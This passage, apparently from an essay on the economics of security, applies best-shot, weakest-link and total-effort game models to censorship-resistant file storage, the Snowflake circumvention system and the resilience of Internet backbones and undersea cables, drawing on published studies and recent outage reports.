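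Grossklags and colleagues draw this distinction using BitTorrent, a file-sharing system in which users fetch pieces of a file from many machines at once. They treat slowing a transfer as a total-effort problem (average version) and removing information as a best-shot problem, because the information stays public "as long as a single node" serving it is unharmed. They make a similar point about Internet backbones, where an attacker has to close every route between two points.

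The censor's aim affects whether operators defend. With ten operators and a cost ratio of 0.4, as in the earlier games, one operator would defend against removal, but none would defend against a slowdown. A network with one defender keeps its documents, but a censor can still cut its speed by 90%. That hardly matters for a page of text, but it could make video unwatchable.

For the claim about removal, Grossklags and colleagues cite a 2004 paper by the Cambridge computer scientists Danezis and Anderson, *The Economics of Censorship Resistance*, which contains no best-shot game.

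### Danezis and Anderson's model

Danezis and Anderson asked where a network should keep its files. Some early designs, including Anderson's Eternity Service, scattered files at random across all nodes, in the hope that censorship would then inconvenience everyone and so meet wider opposition. In others, such as Gnutella and Kazaa, users served the files they had chosen to download.

The model has two kinds of content, red and blue, and each node has a preferred mix. A left-wing reader might want to pass on 80% *Guardian* articles and 20% *Telegraph* articles, for example. A node that can hold T files gets a utility of

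T × [1 − (share of red held − preferred share of red)²]

so it likes to serve many files and likes the mix to match its taste. A censor then tries to impose a different mix. The node can divert t of its capacity from serving files to resistance, such as hiring lawyers, and it defeats the censor with probability t/T. If it spent everything on resistance it would certainly win, but it would have no capacity left to serve anything.

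Let u be the node's utility per file if it wins and w its utility per file if the censor wins. Its expected utility is

(T − t) × [(t/T)·u + (1 − t/T)·w]

and the budget that maximises this is

t = T × (u − 2w) / (2(u − w))

This is positive only if u is more than twice w. A node therefore fights only if censorship would more than halve its utility.

In Danezis and Anderson's example, a node has a capacity of 100 and a preferred share of 95% red files. The censor wants to cut the red share to 10%. If storage is random, 60% of the node's files are red before the censor acts.

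| | Self-chosen storage | Random storage |
|---|---|---|
| Utility per file if the node wins (u) | 1 | 0.8775 |
| Utility per file if the censor wins (w) | 0.2775 | 0.2775 |
| Optimal defence budget | 30.8 | 26.9 |
| Expected utility with that budget | 34.6 | 32.1 |
| Utility without resistance | 27.75 | 27.75 |

The node spends more on defending files it chose than files assigned to it at random. Danezis and Anderson assume that the censor must spend as much on an attack as the node spends on defence, and they prove that self-chosen storage always takes at least as many resources to censor as random storage. With either budget, though, the node loses about seven times in ten, because its chance of winning is t/T.

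A less ambitious censor would meet no resistance. In a second example, the node prefers 80% red content and the censor imposes 40%. The node's utility per file falls only from 1 to 0.84, so it spends nothing on defence. When nodes choose what they store, none fights unless the imposed share differs from its preferred share by at least 71 percentage points. A censor who cut red content to 40% everywhere would therefore face no opposition, even from nodes that wanted only red. Danezis and Anderson acknowledge that this tolerance of mild censorship comes from their choice of utility function.

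Random storage has a further weakness when nodes have different preferences. Suppose half the nodes prefer 90% red files and half prefer 10%, and the censor wants to remove all red files. The blue-leaning nodes won't resist under either system. Random storage puts only half of the red files on nodes that will resist, while self-chosen storage puts 90% of them there.

The model involves no free riding. A node's survival depends only on its own budget, and a node cares only about the files it serves itself, so it gains nothing if another node keeps a copy. However, Danezis and Anderson note that a legal victory over one node may set a precedent that makes the next case cheaper for the censor, which would make defence partly a public good. They leave open whether that defence would depend on the least effort, the greatest effort or the sum of efforts, and refer readers to Varian.

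Any of the three rules could plausibly describe lawsuits. The weakest-link rule applies if a single badly argued case lets the censor win all the others. The best-shot rule applies if one well-funded defendant can win a ruling that protects everyone, and total effort is the better description if the defendants pay into a common legal fund. The citation therefore supports the idea that nodes spend money to resist censorship, but not the claim that only the strongest node matters.

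### When the best copy is all that counts

If two copies of a document each survive an attack with probability 0.9, the document's chance of survival under the maximum rule is 0.9. As with the two missile batteries, the true chance is higher if the attacks succeed or fail independently, at 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99.

Independent survival is really a total-effort problem. Let e be a copy's survival probability, with a subscript for each copy. The chance that at least one of N copies survives is

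1 − (1 − e₁)(1 − e₂) … (1 − e_N)

Now measure the effort behind each copy as x = −ln(1 − e). Multiplying the chances of failure is then the same as adding the efforts, so the chance of survival becomes

1 − exp(−(x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N))

where exp is the exponential function. This is the sum version of the total-effort rule, with the same function as in the earlier examples of Varian's model. A copy with e = 0.9 represents an effort of 2.30, and two such copies add up to 4.61, which gives 0.99.

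On this scale, a total effort of 2.30 keeps the document available 90% of the time, however the nodes divide that effort. They could keep one copy that survives 90% of the time, or ten copies that each survive 21% of the time. Under the maximum rule, those ten copies would keep the document available only 21% of the time.

Varian's prediction about who defends also requires the cost to be proportional to x. Going from 90% to 99% then costs as much as going from nothing to 90%, and certainty would cost an infinite amount. In the game of Grossklags and colleagues, each percentage point of protection costs the same all the way to 100%. If nodes survive independently and face that cost, the game is again a volunteer's dilemma. It still has an equilibrium with one perfect defender. In another equilibrium, every node chooses a survival probability equal to its earlier probability of defending,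 and larger groups are again less safe.

The maximum rule is exactly right only if the same attack hits every copy and defeats each one whose defence is below a certain level. Suppose a censor develops one method, whose strength is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and a copy survives if its defence is stronger than the method. A copy with a defence of 0.9 survives 90% of the time. Adding a second copy with a defence of 0.6, or even 0.9, does not raise the chance that at least one survives, because any method that defeats the first copy also defeats the second.

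Many real threats probably combine the two patterns. In the middle column of this table, there is a 5% chance that one method destroys every copy, and otherwise the copies fail independently. Each copy on its own survives 90% of the time in all three columns.

| Copies | One shared attack | Partly shared | Independent attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 90% | 94.7% | 99% |
| 3 | 90% | 95.0% | 99.9% |
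| 10 | 90% | 95.0% | almost 100% |

If the copies share even a small risk, adding more soon stops helping. After the second or third, the operators would do better to make the copies differ from one another.

### Is one working proxy enough?

Snowflake, a volunteer-run system, gives some evidence about which pattern real censors produce. It helps people in censored countries reach Tor, a network that hides who is communicating with whom. Snowflake relays traffic instead of storing documents, so the equivalent of a surviving copy is a computer outside the country, called a proxy, that a user can still reach.

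*Snowflake, a censorship circumvention system using temporary WebRTC proxies* (Bocovich, Breault and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which volunteers run small proxies, mostly as browser extensions. A user's software contacts a central server, the broker, which assigns it a proxy. The proxy passes the user's traffic to a server called a bridge, which feeds it into Tor. If a volunteer closes the browser, the user's software gets another proxy and resumes the session.

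Each user needs only one reachable proxy. But a browser proxy typically serves only one user at a time, so the network needs a large total capacity. A surviving document does not have this limit, because reading it does not use it up.

Fares, Fulsundar and Hopper (2026), in *The Game Has Changed*, simulated a system of this kind against different censors. When 250 proxies arrived for every 200 users, most users connected even against a censor who blocked every proxy it discovered. Results were worse when proxies and users arrived in equal numbers, even with no censor. The number of volunteer proxies affected access more than the censor's strategy did.

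Proxies also differ in which users they can serve. Some home and office routers accept so few kinds of incoming connection that a user behind one can't connect to a volunteer whose router is equally strict. These users can connect only to "unrestricted" proxies, which mostly run on rented servers. In June 2025, Snowflake averaged about 2,400 unrestricted proxies a day, compared with 159,700 restricted ones.

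Chen, Bocovich and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Practical Enumeration and Blocking Attacks on the Snowflake Circumvention System*, measured how well this pool would withstand a censor who posed as a user. For 48 days in May and June 2025, they slowly requested proxies from the real broker, without connecting to any, and collected 21,443 addresses. They then estimated how many times a user would have to retry if a censor had blocked every address seen on earlier days. If a fraction p of the broker's answers are still usable, the expected number of retries is (1 − p)/p.

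| What the censor blocks | Expected retries, restricted proxies | Expected retries, unrestricted proxies |
|---|---|---|
| Each proxy address already seen | 26.5 | 24.6 |
| Every network in which a proxy has appeared | 1,349 | 3,014 |

Blocking single addresses is close to the case of independent attacks. Only about 4% of the answers would still work. But if each try were an independent draw, a user would have a 97% chance of finding a working proxy within 100 tries. With three seconds between tries, as in Chen and colleagues' simulations, the average wait would be a little over a minute. New addresses also keep appearing. Bocovich and colleagues found that half of the pool's addresses changed in about 20 hours.

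Blocking a whole network, such as all the customers of one Internet provider, makes proxies fail together. The average wait would then be more than an hour for restricted proxies and two and a half hours for unrestricted ones. To cause these delays, a censor would have to block hundreds of networks, including cloud providers that host many popular websites. Blocking only the most common 1% of networks would affect none of the 100 most popular sites but would remove about 30% of the proxies. If the broker drew evenly from the whole list, users would still need less than one retry on average. Chen and colleagues did not count the disruption to uses of residential networks other than visiting websites.

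Having many proxies therefore makes Snowflake safer, contrary to the maximum rule, but by less than one would expect from their number. Chen and colleagues likewise conclude that the pool's size is not an adequate measure of its resistance.

### When every proxy fails at once

In spring 2026, Russia found a way to recognise the standalone Snowflake proxy, the version for servers, by its "fingerprint", a pattern in the messages that set up an encrypted connection. Fifield (2026), in *2026 March update*, reported signs of the new blocking in one bridge's traffic. In April, the Tor Project (2026) asked everyone running the standalone proxy to update it or change a setting so that its fingerprint would vary. Russia had not blocked the browser-based versions.

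The maximum rule nearly fits this case. Another thousand standalone proxies with the old fingerprint would also have been easy targets for the censor. A browser proxy could survive because its software was different, even if it was slower and less reliable. As in a best-shot game, one team could write the repair for everybody, but each operator then had to install it.

Fares and colleagues note that Snowflake's outages have come from censors blocking types of traffic, not from collecting lists of proxies. Their simulation did not include traffic blocking, so its encouraging results apply mainly to proxy collection, which has done less damage.

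Users can switch to another tool when one method fails. Tor Project support staff reported that most mobile providers in Russia seemed to be blocking obfs4, another way of disguising Tor traffic, and that use of Snowflake and a third method, WebTunnel, had increased since July 2025. But none of the Tor-based tools worked during periods when Russia allowed access only to approved services.

Iran went further in a shutdown that began on 8 January 2026. The number of Tor users in the country fell almost to zero and all three methods failed together, according to Snowflake Daily Operations (2026), a group that raises money for one of the bridges. All three later returned to higher levels than before. A second shutdown began on 28 February and lasted until 26 May. Snowflake Daily Operations reported that in April Iran allowed connections to a few destinations, but too few for Snowflake to work.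 Volunteers abroad cannot help, however many there are, when almost no traffic can leave the country.

Snowflake also has parts that every user depends on. A user has to reach the broker before getting a proxy, and Bocovich and colleagues point out that the whole system is only as strong as the weaker of these two connections, so the weakest-link rule applies here. There are several ways to contact the broker, and a user needs only one that works and that their software knows about. When a change at a web-hosting company broke the usual method in September 2023, the number of users dropped, and they took time to switch to a replacement.

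### Who carries the load

Well over 100,000 addresses offer a proxy on a typical day, whereas in the best-shot model one volunteer would run a proxy and everyone else would rely on it. Most volunteers live outside the censored countries, so they are not protecting themselves from a loss, and running a browser extension takes very little effort. They resemble the enthusiasts in the volunteer's dilemma, who act whatever the others do.

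The work is still spread very unevenly. In Chen and colleagues' measurements, the top 1% of restricted proxies, about 130 machines, made up 35.8% of the broker's answers. For unrestricted proxies, the figure was 28.3%. These are shares of offers, not traffic, but the same machines are also more likely to serve users.

Small proxies matter most when demand rises. As users in Iran rushed to Snowflake in June 2025, the number of proxies that Chen and colleagues saw each day fell from 1,033 to 552 on Internet providers' networks, which mostly serve homes, but only from 1,006 to 951 on hosting companies' networks. This is probably because the home proxies were busy with one user each, so the broker had stopped offering them. The large servers could take more users, so the broker kept offering them, which also made them easier for a censor to find.

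Relying on a few strong nodes is risky if the network can't check who runs them. Snowflake's broker used to favour proxies that reported serving few users, and it didn't check the numbers they sent. In a simulation, Chen and colleagues added two hostile proxies that contacted the broker every second and reported serving −1 users. The broker offered them to almost 20% of users. The proxies could have recorded those users' addresses or refused to carry their traffic. Snowflake's developers stopped accepting negative numbers in April 2026.

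Snowflake's bridges come closest to having a single defender. For most of its history, Snowflake had only one bridge, and the second added capacity but no resistance to blocking, because users never contact a bridge directly. According to Snowflake Daily Operations, donors paid €4,129.50 for the first bridge's bandwidth in 2025, a small bill for a service with tens of thousands of users, nearly all of whom can free ride. Unlike the cost of defence in a best-shot game, this bill rises with the number of people who benefit. Users and traffic at the first bridge nearly doubled when Iran's long shutdown ended in May 2026.

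When Snowflake's second bridge was out of service from 2 to 13 August 2025, one working bridge was not quite enough, because the first took over only some of the second's users. The user's software chooses the bridge, and a session that begins on one bridge cannot continue on the other.

Psiphon, another circumvention tool, had more than 9.5 million daily users in Iran on 30 January 2026. As the restrictions grew, half of its traffic ran through relay stations hosted by Iranians abroad, according to Psiphon's *to russians with love* (2026). Danezis and Anderson expected people to defend the material they care about, and these volunteers had a personal reason to help. But they shared the work among many stations, and each station added capacity, as in a total-effort game.

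## Backbone networks, where one open route is enough

An Internet backbone is the set of high-capacity cables and routers that carries traffic between cities, countries and continents. Two of its nodes usually have several routes between them, so traffic can take another route when one closes. An attacker who wants to separate the two nodes has to close every route, so this looks like another best-shot game, with routes in place of copies of a document.

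### Who defends a route?

Pal and Hui fit the backbone into their model by treating each path between two backbone nodes as a single node. Traffic gets through as long as at least one of these nodes is unharmed. Suppose three routes join Denver and Chicago. Traffic can switch between any of them, so each of the three nodes must be a neighbour of the other two, and the neighbour-only game gives the same results as the network-wide one. All three also have the same number of neighbours, so Pal and Hui's main finding, that better-connected users invest less and do better, does not help predict which route somebody will defend.

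It is also unclear who the players are. In a best-shot game, a player who doesn't defend loses nothing as long as somebody else does. But a company that owns one of the three cables has to pay for the repair if its cable breaks, and may lose customers to the other two, so it has a reason to protect the cable even if the others are perfectly safe. The operators of the networks at either end don't care which cable survives, but they usually don't control how well the owners protect the cables. If a single company owned all three routes, it wouldn't care which survived either, but it would have nobody to free ride on.

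The networks at the ends can buy capacity on more than one route. Internet providers typically have several access points and reroute traffic if one fails, according to Fortune (2025). This mainly protects the buyer's own traffic, so it is more like self-insurance than a shared defence.

### The strongest of the weakest segments

A long route often crosses several owners' property. Durairajan, Barford and colleagues (2015), in *InterTubes*, for example, found a lease showing that the cable company Cox used another provider's fibre between two cities in Florida. A route works only if all of its segments do, so the weakest-link rule applies within each route and the best-shot rule applies between routes. Suppose the three routes have two segments each:

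| Route | Strength of its segments | Strength of the route |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 and 0.4 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.7 and 0.6 | 0.6 |
| C | 0.8 and 0.5 | 0.5 |

The protection level is the maximum of the three minimums:

max[min(0.9, 0.4), min(0.7, 0.6), min(0.8, 0.5)] = 0.6

The segments average 0.65 on every route, but only route B's weaker segment determines the result. Strengthening the 0.9 segment changes nothing, because route A still fails at its other segment. The only small improvement that helps is to strengthen the 0.6 segment, and this stops helping at 0.7, when the other half of route B becomes the weaker one. (All of this assumes that an attack defeats every segment below a certain strength. If the segments failed independently, the connection would survive 78% of the time and every segment would matter.)

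Split ownership also changes the game. Suppose six firms own one segment each, and each firm loses 1 if the connection fails. The segments start with no protection, and each firm can fully defend its own at a cost of 0.4. In one kind of equilibrium, the two owners of a single route both defend and the other four firms free ride. But nobody defending is also an equilibrium, because a firm that defended alone would pay 0.4 and still lose 1 when the other half of its route failed. The firms then lose 6 in total, although defending both segments of one route would have protected them all for 0.8.

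This could not happen when each route had one owner and k was below 1. Here, a firm that owned both halves of a route would break the deadlock, because it would pay 0.8 to avoid a loss of 1. If k were above 0.5, even that firm would not defend the route unless somebody else contributed.

### When the attacker turns from hosts to routes

Grossklags and colleagues point out that one connection can involve more than one of these rules. An attacker who wants to disrupt communication between two computers may first attack the less secure one, which makes the game weakest-link. Once both computers are secure enough, the attacker may attack the routes between them instead, and the game becomes best-shot.

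In the example, "secure enough" means a strength of 0.6. If the two computers have strengths of 0.3 and 0.8, the connection's protection level is 0.3. Raising the weaker computer to 0.6 doubles the protection level, but spending more on the computers after that adds no protection until somebody strengthens a route. This applies only if the attacker wants to stop the communication, because cutting a cable doesn't help a thief who wants the files on one of the computers.

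### An attacker has to win everywhere

A best-shot defence gives the attacker a weakest-link task, because the attack fails if even one route stays open. To block all three routes above, the attacker would target the weaker segment of each and have to overcome strengths of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.5. The highest of these, 0.6, equals the protection level.

Clark and Konrad (2007), in *Asymmetric Conflict*, study the opposite case, in which a defender must hold every front and an attacker needs to win only one. The defender is at a considerable disadvantage and sometimes gives up without any effort. On a backbone, the attacker has the harder task. Chowdhury et al. (2016) give the parallel of terrorist groups that face several intelligence agencies. Any one agency can uncover a plot, and a single detected plot can expose the whole group.

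So far, the attacker's strength has been fixed. Varian lets the attacker choose it, in a contest with one defender. The defender makes an effort x at a unit cost of c and gets v if the system works. The attacker makes an effort y at a unit cost of d and gets w if the system fails. The chance P that the system works depends on the difference between the efforts, so the payoffs are

defender: v · P(x − y) − c · x

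attacker: w · [1 − P(x − y)] − d · y

Varian concludes that the outcome depends on whether the defender's cost-benefit ratio, c/v, is lower than the attacker's, d/w. If c/v is lower, the attacker gives up, and the defender makes just enough effort to keep the attacker away. If d/w is lower, the defender has to make the largest effort it can, and the attacker makes just enough effort to hold the defender at that level.

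But this does not follow from Varian's assumptions. Because defence has diminishing returns, each further unit of attack removes a more valuable unit of defence, so attack has increasing returns. Varian looks for the point where the attacker's marginal gain equals its marginal cost, but with increasing returns that point is the attacker's worst choice. The attacker does best either by staying out or by attacking as hard as is useful.

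Suppose P is the same function as in the earlier examples and equals zero if the attack matches the defence. Let both unit costs be 1, v be 10 and w be 3. Varian's rule predicts that the attacker makes no effort and the defender supplies 2.30. An inactive attacker would then get 0.30 on average, since the system fails 10% of the time anyway. If it attacked with an effort of 2.30, the system would certainly fail and the attacker would keep 0.70, so it attacks. The defender's best response is to double its effort to 4.61, which makes attacking unprofitable. Once the attacker withdraws, the defender can go back to 2.30, and the cycle starts again.

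With a defence of 2.30, the attacker stays out only if w is below about 2.6, whereas the limit under Varian's rule is 10. The prediction can still hold if the attacker's maximum effort is small. For example, if y could not exceed 1, attacking would not be worthwhile at w = 3.

### Guarding one route at random

When neither side can settle on a fixed choice, both have to randomise. Kovenock and Roberson (2017), in *The Optimal Defense of Networks of Targets*, analyse a contest of this kind over many targets, where the side that commits more force to a target always wins it. Their defender has to hold every network in a group, but they point out that swapping the two players' roles gives the results for the best-shot case.

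For a backbone whose routes share no segments, the exchanged result is that the defender guards at most one route at a time, chosen at random, and covers every segment of it. The attacker strikes at most one segment on each route. The outcome depends on the number of routes and on how many segments each has. If both sides have 100 at stake and every route has two segments, the formulas give:

| Number of routes | Defender's average payoff | Attacker's average payoff | Chance that the defender does nothing | Chance that the attacker does nothing |
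|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 50 | 50% | 0% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 33 | 0 | 0% | 33% |
| 6 | 67 | 0 | 0% | 67% |

Extra routes therefore help the defender, even though the defender never guards more than one of them. Adding segments to the routes hurts the defender. If each of the three routes had four segments instead of two, the defender's payoff would fall from 33 to 0 and the attacker's would rise from 0 to 25. With equal stakes, the defender has the advantage if the sum of 1/n over all routes is more than 1, where n is the number of segments on a route.

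Kovenock and Roberson also cite an experiment in which one side needed to win only a single target. When the larger force always won, the side needing a single target concentrated on one randomly chosen target more than 80% of the time, as the theory predicts.

The strategy requires one defender who controls every segment and can change which route it guards without the attacker finding out. A navy could patrol cables this way. The owner of a buried cable can't move its protection from week to week, and six separate owners would have to agree on a secret schedule.

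### Fines and free riders

In Fultz and Grossklags's model, one attacker chooses how many defenders to target and how hard to attack them. The attacker gains whatever they lose, but each attack carries a risk of a fine. Under the best-shot rule, the attacker targets either everyone or nobody, because its gain rises in proportion to the number of targets while each additional target adds less to its chance of being fined.

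Suppose ten firms would each lose $50,000, and the attacker has a 10% chance of being caught for each target. Attacking all ten would earn $500,000 and carry a 65% risk of a fine, so only a fine above about $768,000 would deter the attacker. With a single target, the threshold would be $500,000. Large networks are therefore harder to protect by punishment.

Fultz and Grossklags conclude that identical defenders in a best-shot game remain vulnerable to a motivated attacker. When the attacker chooses at the same time as the firms, even the equilibrium in which one firm always defends disappears. If one firm always defended, the attacker would stay away to avoid the fine. The firm would then have no reason to keep paying for defence, and if it stopped, the attacker would return. Suppose nine of the firms will not defend, defence costs the tenth $20,000 and the fine is $100,000. In the mixed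 equilibrium, the tenth firm defends 87% of the time and the attacker strikes 40% of the time, so an attack succeeds about 5% of the time. The attack rate equals the cost of defence divided by the loss from a successful attack, so cheaper defence leads to fewer attacks.

If the attacker can see the defence before deciding whether to attack, the firm pays $20,000 to avoid a certain loss of $50,000, and the attacker does nothing. A defender in this position should therefore advertise its defences, whereas Kovenock and Roberson's defender should hide which route it is guarding.

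Attackers can have coordination problems too. In Fultz and Grossklags' games where attackers limit their force to avoid provoking the defenders, a lone attacker could use a force of 0.4, but five attackers facing the same costs could use only about 0.1 each. With enough attackers, the expected fine exceeds what each of them earns. They would then do better to quit, but once all had quit, one of them could profit by starting again. Fultz and Grossklags suggest that this competition may help explain why some malicious programs remove others, as the Netsky virus did with Mydoom.

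### Routes that share a trench

All of these calculations assume that the routes are separate. Durairajan and colleagues checked this assumption for the United States by mapping the long-distance fibre of 20 Internet providers, using the companies' own maps and public records such as permits and leases. Their map had 2,411 links between 273 cities, but those links ran through only 542 conduits, the tubes or trenches that hold the fibre.

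| Number of the 20 providers in a conduit | Share of the 542 conduits |
|---|---|
| At least two | 89.67% |
| At least three | 63.28% |
| At least four | 53.50% |
| More than 17 | 2.2% (12 conduits) |

Nineteen of the 20 providers shared the conduits between Salt Lake City and Denver, Phoenix and Tucson, and Philadelphia and New York. Between Portland and Seattle, the map showed 18 providers in one conduit, and data on Internet traffic routes suggested that another 13 used it too. A company that buys service from two providers to be safe may therefore have both connections in the same trench.

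A shared segment limits every route that uses it. If routes A, B and C all passed through one trench with a strength of 0.3, the protection level would fall from 0.6 to 0.3, and no improvement elsewhere would raise it, so the number of routes can be very misleading. By Menger's theorem, a standard result in graph theory, the smallest number of segments an attacker has to cut to block every route equals the largest number of routes that have no segment in common.

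Durairajan and colleagues did not publish the number of cuts that would split the American network, explaining that their map was incomplete and that such figures have security implications. They consider a split very unlikely because traffic could also travel by undersea cable.

The average number of providers sharing a company's conduits can also be misleading. Suddenlink, a cable company, had the lowest average in the study. But it had few alternative paths, so it had to use some heavily shared conduits to reach certain places. Level 3 and EarthLink could reach many destinations without using the most heavily shared conduits.

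Providers share conduits because digging new ones is expensive. Each provider that joins an existing trench saves money, but its customers lose some of the benefit of a separate route. "Dig once" policies, which encourage companies to lay their fibre together, have the same effect.

Reducing the risk may not require much digging, however. For the 12 most crowded conduits, Durairajan and colleagues calculated that rerouting each provider through one or two existing conduits it did not already use would achieve nearly all the possible reduction in sharing.

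### What happened when cables broke

Two cables in the Baltic Sea broke on 17 and 18 November 2024. In an early analysis of Internet measurements, Aben found that 20–30% of the paths became slower but saw no sign that the breaks had increased data loss. Stergiopoulos (2025), in *How the Internet Routed Around Cable Damage in the Baltic Sea*, reports that of 2,141 paths between Germany and Finland, 1,044 changed course within a network and another 460 moved to different circuits. The Berkman Klein Center's *A Deep Dive Into the Baltic Sea Cable Cuts* (2024) quotes researchers who credited the region's "ample reservoir of decentralised connectivity".

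The best-shot model predicts this behavior in a well-connected region. Other regions have done worse because one event damaged several cables. On 14 March 2024, an undersea landslide off Côte d'Ivoire damaged four cables. Aben and Vaquero Ortiz (2025) found that traffic took 20 to 30 milliseconds longer and that more of it failed to arrive.

On 6 September 2025, several cables broke in the Red Sea. Associated Press' *Commercial shipping likely cut Red Sea cables that disrupted internet access* lists four affected systems and reports that 15 cables pass through the narrow strait at the sea's southern end. According to 2LT, the working theory was that a single ship had dragged its anchor across all four. Ponraj, in *Anchors Aweigh, Networks Down*, notes that cables that look geographically diverse on paper may still depend on shared physical infrastructure. The Red Sea cables had different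 names and owners, but an anchor could cut them almost as if they were a single segment.

Even so, the region stayed online. ThousandEyes, a network-monitoring company, found that many of the routes it watched lost almost no data, although the data took longer to arrive. The Maritime Executive (2025) reported that Microsoft warned its cloud customers about delays and moved traffic to other routes, but cautioned that undersea repairs take time.

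Slow repairs matter because a second cable can fail before the first is working again, so a series of unrelated accidents can close routes that no single accident could. After the Red Sea damage of early 2024, military activity and legal problems involving the Yemeni government delayed repairs, according to Total Telecom. A timeline in Gulf News (2025) shows two later outages that overlapped. The AAE-1 cable was out from December 2024 to 7 April 2025 and the PEACE cable from 4 to 26 March, so neither was available for about three weeks.

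Many cable breaks are accidents. Anchors cause about 30% of cable faults, or roughly 60 breaks a year, according to 2LT. The models with a strategic attacker do not apply to accidents, which are better described by a fixed probability of damage.

Sabotage is also possible. Greenbaum (2026) reported in *Major Underwater Internet Cable Damage In Australia Raises Suspicions Of Targeted Attacks* that two of Australia's 16 undersea cables were damaged on the same day in August 2026, and that investigators were working on the assumption that the damage was deliberate. An attacker trying to cut Australia off would still have had to disable the other 14. Syria had much less backup, and Telecompaper's *Syria blames sabotage for subsea cable disruption* describes how damage to one cable severely disrupted service across the whole country.

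### Connected, but with less capacity

When cables failed in the Red Sea, users complained mainly of slow service. Ponraj lists poor video calls, unstable cloud applications and delayed payments. The delay comes partly from longer routes and partly from congestion. In *The Red Sea*, Mauldin compares rerouting traffic after a cable failure to closing a six-lane highway and sending the cars down a two-lane road.

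Suppose four cables join two regions. Each can carry 10 terabits per second, and the regions exchange 30:

| Cables still working | Are the regions connected? | Share of the traffic that gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Yes | 100% |
| 3 | Yes | 100% |
| 2 | Yes | 67% |
| 1 | Yes | 33% |
| 0 | No | 0% |

The middle column follows the best-shot rule and the last column follows the total-effort rule, as a file's survival and its download speed do. The total-effort rule here is the sum version, and it applies until there is enough capacity for all the traffic. Grossklags and colleagues mention that some real situations may depend on "the total of the three best shots", as this one does.

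Cable owners can also free ride on one another's spare capacity. Suppose a different company owns each of the four cables and normally sends 7.5 terabits per second through it. If one cable breaks, the other three have just enough spare capacity to take over its traffic. If one of those three companies had saved money by building a cable that carried only 7.5 terabits per second, a third of the diverted traffic could not be rerouted. The regions would still be connected, but the customers of the company whose cable broke would bear the loss.
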